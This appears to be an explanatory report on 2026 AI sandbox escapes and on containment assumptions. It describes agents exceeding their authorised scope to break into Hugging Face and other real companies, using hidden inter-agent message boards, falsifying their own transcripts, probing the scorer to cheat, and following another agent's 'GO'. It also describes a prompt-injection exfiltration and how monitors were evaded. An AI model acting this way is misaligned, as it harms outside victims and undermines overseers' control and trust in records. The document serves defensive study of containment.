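The rise from 17% in May to 42% doesn't cleanly measure progress, because the test conditions differed. OpenAI ran its two models with no time limit, and the Fable scores come from a version with fewer safeguards than the public one. OpenAI also used an updated edition of ExploitGym, which tests models on 869 flaws and keeps them offline. The test's developers had a strong reason to keep models offline after July 2026, when OpenAI's models left their environment during an ExploitGym run and broke into Hugging Face, as The Next Web's *OpenAI Confirms Its AI Broke Out of a Sandbox* reports.

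### Flaws that no one had published

Every successful escape in the first round of SandboxEscapeBench relied on a weakness that was already public. The models' training data probably described many of these weaknesses. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how models would do against an up-to-date sandbox, but they are still relevant to an operator who has left an old flaw unpatched.

Results on V8 suggest that a model's score depends partly on the age of the flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 older V8 flaws, but 39% on 20 flaws from June to August 2026. OpenAI suspects that exposure to the older flaws inflated the first score. The newer set is also harder because it gives no credit for partial progress and may include flaws that can't lead to a full attack.

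OpenAI has a more direct test of unknown flaws, called Sandbox Bench. It has 22 targets modelled on software that the company uses internally, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety testing, the results were:

| Type of software | Targets | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtimes, which run other programs' code | 5 | 4 | 1 |
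| Parsers, which read files | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| Proxies, which control outgoing connections | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The models had the source code of each target. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these programs, because, for example, it puts runtimes inside containers and hardened virtual machines. An operator who relies on only one such layer would have less protection.

OpenAI's experts also had GPT-6 Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system kernel. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. It could use the web and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it ran code outside the browser's sandbox, but the experts later found that the build it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. It escaped the official release's sandbox after another 12 hours. In the kernel test, it found new flaws and gained higher privileges within 12 hours. These are individual demonstrations,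 so they don't show how often the model would succeed.

Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, was more cautious. It gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks used zero-days in browsers. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI also calls its browser and kernel targets hardened, but neither company identifies the products, so the two results are hard to compare. The models also had different resources, with no access to the public internet in Irregular's tests.

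### Told to escape, with nobody watching

A model in SandboxEscapeBench has permission to do whatever it takes to escape, so its score measures ability, not how likely it is to try during ordinary work. After the July incident, OpenAI tested that likelihood by giving models hard or impossible tasks and a tempting target they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to respect such limits, but warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't prove the model will be reliable elsewhere.

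SandboxEscapeBench also had no monitoring during the runs, so models didn't need to avoid detection. In a separate OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra had to escape from deliberately flawed sandboxes while other AI systems monitored it. It sometimes got past a monitor that had access only to its written reasoning, but never one that also had access to its actions. A closely monitored agent may therefore escape less often than the SandboxEscapeBench scores suggest, if someone can stop it in time.

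However, SandboxEscapeBench used a fairly simple agent. Marchand and colleagues expect that web search, lasting memory or better planning tools could raise the scores, and many commercial agents have such features.

The largest gap in these tests is escape from microVMs. Marchand and colleagues excluded hypervisor escapes and leaks through shared hardware. They used the virtual machine only to contain the models, so their scores don't measure how well it would resist an attack. ExploitGym's kernel tests also ran inside virtual machines that the models did not have to escape. Anthropic's models did find the Firecracker memory error described earlier, but finding such a flaw is only the first step in an escape.

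## What happened when AI models left their test environments in 2026?

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real companies' systems while their hacking skills were being tested. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment by exploiting flaws in a server they had permission to contact. Models at the testing contractor Irregular used an internet connection that should have been off. At the UK's AI Security Institute, testers had deliberately given agents internet access, and the agents used it to target real people.

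| Where it happened | When | Kind of failure | How the developer or tester found out | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 to 19 July | broken boundary | security alert on 19 July | 21 July |
| Irregular, testing Anthropic's models | from April | misconfiguration | Anthropic's review of old runs, 23 and 24 July | 30 July |
| Irregular, testing OpenAI's models | not stated | misconfiguration | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
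| Irregular, testing Meta's model | not stated | misconfiguration | not stated | 5 August |
| Irregular, testing Google's models | May | probably misconfiguration | not stated, but Google knew by July | 18 September |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July | misuse of granted access | security alert on 28 July | 4 August |

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had switched off the models' filters against hacking requests, as in the ExploitGym study, so the test environment was the main barrier between the models and the outside world.

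### From a package server to Hugging Face

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, which was allowed to connect to an internal package server that fetched software from the internet. When OpenAI first disclosed the incident, it called this environment "highly isolated" and said its only network access was for installing packages. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory, and many containers logged in to it with the same credentials, which also let them write files there.

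According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the trouble began with tasks that agents could not do. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to get online through the package server and failed. Four days later, another agent lacked a protein database, guessed that agents elsewhere might have it, and left a note on the server asking for a copy. Other agents found such notes the next day and started writing their own.

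This message board worked without a software flaw because the shared credentials gave agents a place that one could write to and another could read, which Lampson called a storage channel in 1973. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw in the server that let them reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. The public learned of the May activity only in August, when OpenAI staff described it at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

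The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents working on ExploitGym scanning the internal network. The agents had used a second flaw to become administrators of the package server. Responders traced the scan to the test and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other machines, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the server.

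OpenAI then discovered the administrator-level break-in. It took the server offline, started a replacement, removed the shared credentials from new runs and blocked the part of the server that contained the second flaw. It reported that flaw to JFrog on 6 July, so at this point it was relying on its own block rather than a patch from JFrog. The incident managers did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July.

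Agents got back online just after midnight UTC on 8 July through a separate, previously unknown flaw in the package server. That afternoon they set up a new message board. OpenAI had trained some of these agents while the first board and the earlier route to the internet were in use. Its later review found that training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and improvising ways to communicate, so those agents were probably better at both from the start.

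The container also failed. On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its container, and that night a second agent independently did the same. The second agent then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It got out through the package server instead, which was outside those controls and could make connections for anyone who knew how to request them.

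Agents then turned to Hugging Face because they guessed that it might hold material about their test. On 10 July, one of them found 14 users' login tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. From 11 July, agents exploited flaws in the way Hugging Face's servers processed datasets. They ran commands on 41 of the company's worker processes, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to a single worker to control of machines in several clusters.

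They ran much of the attack from a sandbox at the cloud company Modal. Modal's chief technology officer, quoted in Willison (2026), said that a customer had left the sandbox open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own isolation had held.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that agents were misusing accounts on its own network, which seemed unrelated. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were investigating the same intruder.

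About five and a half hours passed between the alert on 19 July and the first steps to stop the test. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring, and used a published Linux kernel flaw to escape a container and take over its host. This was a case of patch lag, since a kernel with the fix would have blocked that attack.

OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. It disabled ExploitGym, cut off outgoing connections, removed the package server from the environment and made every run use a microVM. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the hacking. It has since added a second, independent layer of network controls and begun monitoring the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging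 Face.

### What the agents wanted

OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their 2026 paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

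Most of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had an impossible task. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 make up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to end up on the board.

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Each task required a secret flag, and within hours agents had found a way to generate the flags without doing the work. They didn't use it because they expected the scorer to check their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had built no such check, so the agents could apparently have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging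 Face.

If the investigators are right, keeping test answers off the internet would not have prevented the attack. The agents had a working shortcut and broke into another company to find out whether they could use it without being caught.

They also knew they were exceeding their task. Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, and more than 90% quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they wanted to help the other agents and expected the results to be useful. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. The copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take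 part.

Some agents tampered with the evidence. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, the record of at least one command differed from what the agent had run. The cases the investigators found were small trials aimed at the scorer, not at people. OpenAI maintains that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. Either way, an operator who reconstructs an incident from records that agents can reach has to consider that the agents may have changed them.

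The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information, though the investigators report that, apart from the removals they noted, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their remit did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. A reader on LessWrong objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US government transport accident investigators get.

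### The connection at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. All six involved Irregular's test environment, where the models were trying to capture flags from fictional companies. Anthropic had told the models that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

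| Model | What it did | Harm | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one | took credentials and reached several hundred rows of company data | carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | published a malicious software package | the package ran on 15 real systems, and the model stole a security company's credentials | decided it was still in a simulation |
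| Unreleased research model | scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | unauthorised access | stopped |

The connection was already open, so the models did not need to escape, and they used only basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review began. Four days later it tried to contact the three organisations and reached two, neither of which had noticed an intrusion. Anthropic's remedies are closer monitoring of test records and stricter checks on its contractors. It also acknowledges that someone could have found the open connection by checking the network before the tests began.

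It is encouraging that the third model decided to stop, but it did so after the break-in. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into the three incidents, which nobody had designed as a comparison. The models had different tasks and different evidence about where they were.

Other developers had used Irregular too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website, again because the site's address matched the name of a fictional target. Meta confirmed a similar case the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a vulnerability at another company after Irregular mistakenly gave it internet access. According to Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*, the model also altered the company's internal systems. Two days later, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive,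 questioning Meta's containment, its monitoring and how it authorised tests with reduced safeguards.

In May, Google's models broke into three companies during a test that Irregular ran. A model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. According to Willison, Google knew about the break-ins in July but confirmed them only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said it had seen no need to disclose them because the models caused no harm and stopped once they had identified the companies as real.

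*Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the contractor Irregular, traces the problem to one test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name and checked that no such company existed, but missed a little-known website at the matching address. The models also had the internal address of the simulated target, and nearly all of them attacked that. Fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations went wrong, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular says such tests are hard to monitor because an agent doing its job properly already looks like an attacker.

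The name explains the Opus 4.7 incident and several of the later disclosures, but not Anthropic's other two incidents, which took place in different scenarios. All three Anthropic incidents involved the open connection, and checking names more carefully would have prevented only the Opus 4.7 one. Irregular has since disabled the scenario, added safeguards and expanded its manual review of what models do.

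### Internet access on purpose

AISI asked agents to break into a simulated network and let them use the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would (*Incident Report*, 2026). In 10 of 122 runs, agents also acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code, wrote to the project's maintainers under false names, and issued a denial when someone publicly identified the code as malware. A maintainer rejected the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a sandbox, and the agent briefly gained access to that sandbox, according to Willison's description of a diagram in AISI's technical paper.

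On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, which it credits more to human vigilance than to any technical barrier. None of the agents tried to break out of the virtual machines that separated them from AISI's own systems.

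A mistake in the instructions had led agents in some runs to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. The instructions also listed which networks the agents could attack but did not specify how they could use the internet connection. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. It already restricted the network in its other tests.

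Access to the open internet also let agents that had been kept separate share information. Some left public messages and account details for others working on the same challenge. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a login token that another developer's agent had left behind. OpenAI's agents had needed a shared server inside the company to exchange information, but AISI's could use any public website.

OpenAI's agents had already done the same during web research tasks. They exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks by editing public wikis, according to a report by Sydney Von Arx and colleagues that Willison discusses. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its sites and found unauthorised edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and heavy automated traffic. The edits to its test pages seem to have begun on 12 May. Three of the four researchers behind the wiki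 report also found that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public package registry, in May.

In October, Anthropic disclosed further activity by its agents on outside websites. Two sources told the *New York Times*, which Willison quotes, that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's site. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

### Was it all misconfiguration?

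Misconfiguration explains the incidents in Irregular's tests but not in AISI's, where the connection worked as intended, although some summaries attribute every incident to it. It also leaves out most of what happened at OpenAI, where agents found several flaws in the package server that its manufacturer had not known about. Willison counted eight CVEs credited to OpenAI staff in the notes for JFrog's next release. Changing a setting might have kept the agents away from those flaws, but it would not have fixed them.

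Zero-days alone don't explain the incidents either. The message board depended on credentials that OpenAI had chosen to share, the 19 July attack on the host used a flaw that was already public, and many of the Hugging Face credentials were exposed on the internet. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* also warns against treating the disclosures as one escape repeated several times. The incidents need different remedies too. A network check before each run would have caught Irregular's mistake in minutes, but the same check at OpenAI would have found no direct connection to the internet.

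### A security failure or a loss of control?

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making models act as their developers intend. Much of OpenAI's case also fits that description. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, given many of them impossible tasks and let them work for a very long time. Its staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July, but testing continued. The remedies are mostly standard security measures for any company: stronger separation, fewer shared credentials, timely software updates and better alarms.

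The agents' behaviour also depended heavily on their set-up. OpenAI later measured how often models attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the instructions and software it gives to customers. The agents were still trying to pass the test that OpenAI had set. Anthropic likewise saw no sign in its own incidents of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

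The case for calling the incident a loss of control rests on what the agents did with the access they gained. Hundreds of them worked together for days on a project that nobody at OpenAI had assigned. They understood that it was wrong, found flaws they had not been told about, returned after OpenAI had shut them out and experimented with falsifying their own records. Poor server security alone does not explain this behaviour. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation. One of the outside investigators calls it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and suggests that it may be the last one.

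The two views conflict less than they seem to, because "loss of control" can mean either that an operator can no longer stop its agents or that they act against its intentions without its knowledge. The evidence suggests that OpenAI could still stop its agents, since responders shut the test down within about a day of understanding what was happening. But the agents had acted against OpenAI's intentions without its knowledge for more than 11 days, from 8 to 19 July, and the victim noticed before OpenAI did. Ordinary security failures made this possible. OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet without permission on 26 May.

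How much harm agents can do in such a period depends on how quickly someone notices and stops them. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the new rules OpenAI announced on 18 August. Automatic monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitors rely partly on the agents' written reasoning, which does not always reflect what a model is trying to do. In July, though, the agents often stated their plans openly.

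OpenAI reportedly paused training in September after its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes but an automatic shutdown failed. Fifteen minutes is much faster than 11 days, but an alarm limits the damage only if the agents then stop.

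## Which assumptions about containing an agent hold up?

A sandbox limits what a misbehaving agent can do only if certain assumptions are true. Of the eight assumptions below, three fail against the strongest current models, and the other five hold only if the operator does extra work.

| Assumption | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The boundary has no usable flaw | Fails |
| Operators patch known flaws in time | Holds if they promptly update everything the agent can reach |
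| The configuration is as designed | Holds if someone tests it before each run |
| Permitted channels are safe | Fails |
| Escape costs more effort than the agent will spend | Fails |
| Layers fail independently | Holds approximately, if the layers share no code, passwords or services |
| Someone notices escape attempts | Holds if monitoring covers every agent and staff act on alarms |
| The operator can stop the agent in time | Holds if an automatic control blocks dangerous actions before they run |

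### Light, medium and heavy containment

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) planned for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work about as well as a person. They saw containment as a way to test such a system until developers could make it trustworthy, and they sorted containment options by how much each would slow researchers down.

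Light containment uses convenient tools such as virtual machines and firewalls. Medium containment adds modest burdens, such as live supervision from outside that staff test with drills. Heavy containment is for a system that might find any theoretically possible attack, and it may let the system answer only a few yes-or-no questions. Babcock and colleagues expected developers in a race to reject heavy containment because it would put them behind.

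By that scale, most agent sandboxes are light containment, and laboratories combine them with monitoring. An Anthropic risk report, for example, has sections on reviewing agents' activity afterwards, blocking some actions, and sandboxing. The company has become slightly less confident in this combination. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 report raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

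### Flaws, fixes and settings

OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July 2026, but agents still escaped through previously unknown flaws in the package server. Babcock and colleagues had expected this kind of failure. When they checked the CVE catalogue, every major sandbox they looked up had had a critical flaw in the previous two years, and new flaws were appearing fast enough to suggest that many more remained. They thought developers could probably fix all the flaws that humans can easily find, but saw no reason to expect any of these products to contain something smarter than a human.

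In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic reports that the well-tested software in its products (hypervisors, gVisor and the Linux system call filter) has been dependable, and that the part that failed was a proxy the company wrote itself. This is a good reason to use, where possible, older components that have already been heavily attacked. But an agent needs only one flaw to escape, and the developers of Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor were still fixing serious ones in 2026.

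CoSAI (2026), an industry coalition on AI security, says nobody can keep a promise of "zero CVEs". It asks for a weaker standard: no known exploitable flaw in any software that isolates the agent, a measured time for installing fixes, a small attack surface, and a named substitute for any fix that has to wait.

Operators can meet the first of these demands most of the time, because maintainers usually have a fix ready when they publish a flaw. It is harder to install the fix before an agent tries to exploit the flaw. OpenAI reports that its agents could fetch and adapt existing code for their 19 July kernel attack. Operators therefore have to update the host's kernel and every server the agent can contact, as well as the sandbox engine. Installing every available fix would still not have closed the package server's flaws, because nobody had published them.

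Wrong settings may be a more common problem than broken software. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It then searched the records of its recent tests and found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach something outside. It did find several misconfigured sandboxes that models had taken advantage of, but none of these cases compromised outside systems.

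Models are good at finding such mistakes. Opus 4.5 solved the easiest tasks in SandboxEscapeBench every time, and those tasks resemble the settings that Marchand and colleagues associate with developer tools, improvised test set-ups and hurried prototypes. Settings also change, and OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes made over days or weeks can together open a gap that none would have opened alone.

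For this reason, CoSAI compares security controls to ordinary code and wants operators to test them automatically before every run. Such a test would have caught the open connection at Irregular, but not a problem that nobody thought to test for. CoSAI describes an experiment in which models found an error in a sandbox's system call filter. Linux's documentation had contained a warning about that kind of error for a decade, but the sandbox's builders had still made it.

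### Safe destinations and unsafe uses

Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only addresses on an approved list, which included Anthropic's own service because the product needs it to work. An outsider showed that an attacker could use this access to steal a user's files. A planted document contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy checking the traffic allowed the upload because its destination was on the list.

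Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly" and the data still left. It now treats approving an address as granting access to every function available there. It fixed this case by rejecting requests that carry any key except the one issued to that virtual machine. Lampson would have called the connection a legitimate channel that could carry more than its designers intended.

OpenAI's package server was partly a security measure. It let containers install software without contacting public registries directly, which reduced the number of outside connections. The agents then used it as their main way out.

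Some misuse does not involve data leaving. CoSAI cites an Australian case from August 2026 in which a consumer's agent cancelled a stranger's reservation while booking a gym class. The gym's system let any user cancel anyone's booking. A network rule could not have blocked the cancellation without also blocking the booking, because both used the same service. CoSAI therefore wants permissions to specify whose records an agent may change, not just which service it may contact.

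The assumption fails because an approved destination can still have dangerous uses. Operators can narrow a channel by making it read-only or allowing only certain functions, and they can keep passwords from the agent by having a separate program add them to approved requests. A nearly safe channel would resemble the heavy containment of 2017, limited to a handful of yes-or-no answers, and an agent restricted to it couldn't give an office manager a chart.

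### A thousand attempts

OpenAI advises defenders to stop assuming that the limits of individual people's attention and coordination will hold back an attack. Its own agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, whereas a human attacker would usually stop after enough failed attempts.

How much this persistence matters depends on why attempts fail. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent. This might describe an attack that depends on rare timing. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

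1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 = 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

Suppose instead that 0.1% is the chance that the sandbox contains any usable flaw. Then 999 out of 1,000 such sandboxes have no usable flaw, and more attempts won't help the agent escape them. In the remaining one, a persistent agent will probably succeed. The overall chance of escape can't rise above 0.1%, however many attempts the agent makes.

Real systems tend to fall between the two. In a test reported by Anthropic, about 0.1% of single prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded, rising to 5% to 6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted each time. The figure after 100 attempts would have been about 9.5% (1 − 0.999^100) if the attempts were independent, and still 0.1% if they all depended on one fixed weakness. The test measured the model's own resistance, so a sandbox may behave differently.

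Removing flaws helps in both cases, but limiting the number of attempts helps mainly when each attempt has an independent chance of success. Babcock and colleagues valued alarms partly because they penalise failed attempts and stop an AI from building on its progress. OpenAI's agents lost little when a single attempt failed, because other agents could read about it on the message board.

Some evidence supports the assumption that an agent will give up before it escapes. GPT-5.2 often quit early in container tests, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and GPT-6 Astra needed 41 hours to get out of an official browser release. But a laboratory can easily afford 41 hours of computing, and many container escapes cost about a dollar. Relying on the agent to give up is also risky because developers deliberately train models to persist on hard tasks.

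### When one failure defeats two layers

Babcock and colleagues did not expect any single barrier to hold. They grouped sandboxing methods by type and advised combining different types, because two tools of the same type tend to have similar weaknesses. OpenAI now wants overlapping controls that are independent of one another, and the NCSC gives similar advice.

The benefit of a second layer depends heavily on whether the two layers fail independently. If each layer fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail at once only 0.01% of the time.

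Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause, such as a flaw in the kernel under both. That cause defeats both layers 0.1% of the time. Each layer also fails from a separate cause 0.9% of the time, and these failures coincide about 0.008% of the time (0.009 × 0.009). The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% for fully independent layers.

Adding layers does not help much if they share a weakness. A third layer that the same kernel flaw could defeat would lower the total chance of escape only from 0.11% to 0.10%. If all three layers were independent, adding the third would lower it from 0.01% to 0.0001%.

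In practice, layers of containment have often failed from a shared cause. The shared package server gave OpenAI's agents a way around the network controls, and the kernel flaw in Vercel's service opened a way past both the guest kernel and Firecracker.

One layer of defense can also weaken another. Companies that tried Cowork asked why their security software couldn't monitor Claude. Anthropic explained that the virtual machine confining Claude also kept that software out. Administrators can retrieve activity logs afterwards, but this is slower than live monitoring.

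Other pairs of defences are nearly independent. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 tries. Its training to resist planted instructions was little help because the request came from its own user. Blocking outgoing connections or keeping the passwords outside the sandbox would have stopped the theft regardless of who had asked.

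### Seeing an attempt in time to stop it

In a test that CoSAI recounts from a footnote in Anthropic's April 2026 system card, a simulated user asked Claude Mythos Preview to escape its container and send a message. The model did so, and the Anthropic researcher testing it, who was in a park at the time, learned of its success from the model's email rather than from an alarm. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic noted that the test computer was separate from the systems holding the model itself, and that the incident did not show a complete escape from containment.

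Gaps in monitoring and review explain many of the missed attempts. OpenAI already automatically monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but did not do so for the July tests. Anthropic had concentrated its monitoring on internal agents and generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. Its later search of 141,006 past runs missed some that also had internet access. In August, while collecting records for outside investigators, Anthropic discovered a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

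Anthropic's August risk report, discussed on the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), includes a smaller case. An agent following outdated instructions started helper agents with their permission checks turned off and outside the company's monitoring. Staff found out when a helper deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the helper meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

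An alarm also helps only if people believe it. Babcock and colleagues warned that developers might ignore or disable a tripwire, an automatic check that shuts a system down, if it seemed to give false alarms. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated a genuine alarm and let the test continue. Similarly, automatic monitors at Anthropic flagged some training environments as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, and the faulty environments stayed in use for longer than they should have.

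Monitoring can work well when it is in place. AISI's staff isolated their machines within an hour of an alert, and OpenAI's current monitors flag much of the July activity when the company replays the records. But for its reviews after the incident, OpenAI adjusted its monitors to look for known behaviour, so good results there are weaker evidence that the monitors would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

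Whether the operator can act in time depends on how fast the agent does harm. CoSAI counts 17,600 actions over four and a half days in the July attack on Hugging Face, or about 160 an hour. OpenAI's new rules allow up to an hour for an alert and a pause, and at that rate an agent could take another 160 actions in that time. An operator can rebuild a wrecked server, but nobody can recall leaked data. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published had run on 15 systems within an hour.

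Blocking an agent's action before it runs is therefore more useful than raising a fast alarm afterwards. For its hacking tests, Anthropic has built a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable. If an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the command, ends the task and alerts a person. No such filter catches everything. The automatic approval mode in Claude Code catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run.

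### How a model differs from a human attacker

Human attackers were behind nearly all the sandbox escapes recorded since the 1970s. Karger and Schell spent 15 months on Multics, and Pinkie Pie had to chain six bugs to break out of Chrome's sandbox. Models differ from human attackers in ways that mostly make containment harder.

AI agents don't get tired, and an operator can start a thousand copies as easily as one. Each copy starts with the original's full skill and can continue another's work. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's package server, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI concludes that groups of agents can combine small weaknesses into an attack that defenders would miss if they assessed each weakness separately. Copying is easiest when anyone can download the model. CoSAI reports that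 one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, left a test sandbox in August 2026 to look up the answers on GitHub.

Models' training data also includes much of the public record of past attacks. Babcock and colleagues wanted developers to keep security books, software manuals and psychology texts away from a contained AI. They argued that this would work better than ordinary secrecy because developers control everything the AI learns from. Developers of general-purpose models have since largely given up that advantage by training on enormous amounts of public text. An operator can still withhold local facts, such as which alarms are running.

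An agent starts inside the operator's systems, often with some of their passwords. CoSAI recommends treating an agent as an insider threat because of its access and skills, whatever its intentions.

Models have weaknesses of their own. They often crash the sandbox they are attacking, which a careful human would avoid. The agents in July got in each other's way, and one complained on the message board that another group's programs were blocking its work and did not pause when asked. They also trusted messages from agents they did not know. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because running code on Hugging Face's servers would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and carried on.

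The July agents constantly wrote down their plans where the defender could read them, which human intruders rarely do. That may not last, because developers could accidentally train models to hide their reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid scoring models on their written reasoning for this reason, but found that it had done so by mistake in a fraction of its training runs.

### What the defender controls

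An operator of AI agents has more control than a bank, which has to defend itself on an internet it doesn't own against people it can't see. The operator owns the machine, the kernel, the files and every connection, so it can decide what the agent finds there. Anthropic points out that a password can't be stolen from a sandbox that never contained it, whether the threat is a careless user, an attacker or the model.

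The operator can also use the model to test the sandbox before using it for real work. Anthropic asks outside testers of its unreleased models to have the model examine the settings for weaknesses, then try to escape under close supervision. During this test, the model has no internet access, should ideally be inside a second sandbox, and must stop and report if it escapes. After an incident, an operator can run the same model again with one detail changed to see what would have made it stop, which investigators can't do with a human intruder. Anthropic is rerunning its models this way to learn whether they knew they were attacking real companies.

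Removing the network is the most powerful of these options. If the office manager's script already has the package it needs to draw a chart, it doesn't need network access. But Babcock and colleagues pointed out that an AI on a disconnected machine could still falsify its test results, tamper with the monitoring or alter the hardware so that its changes survived a restart.

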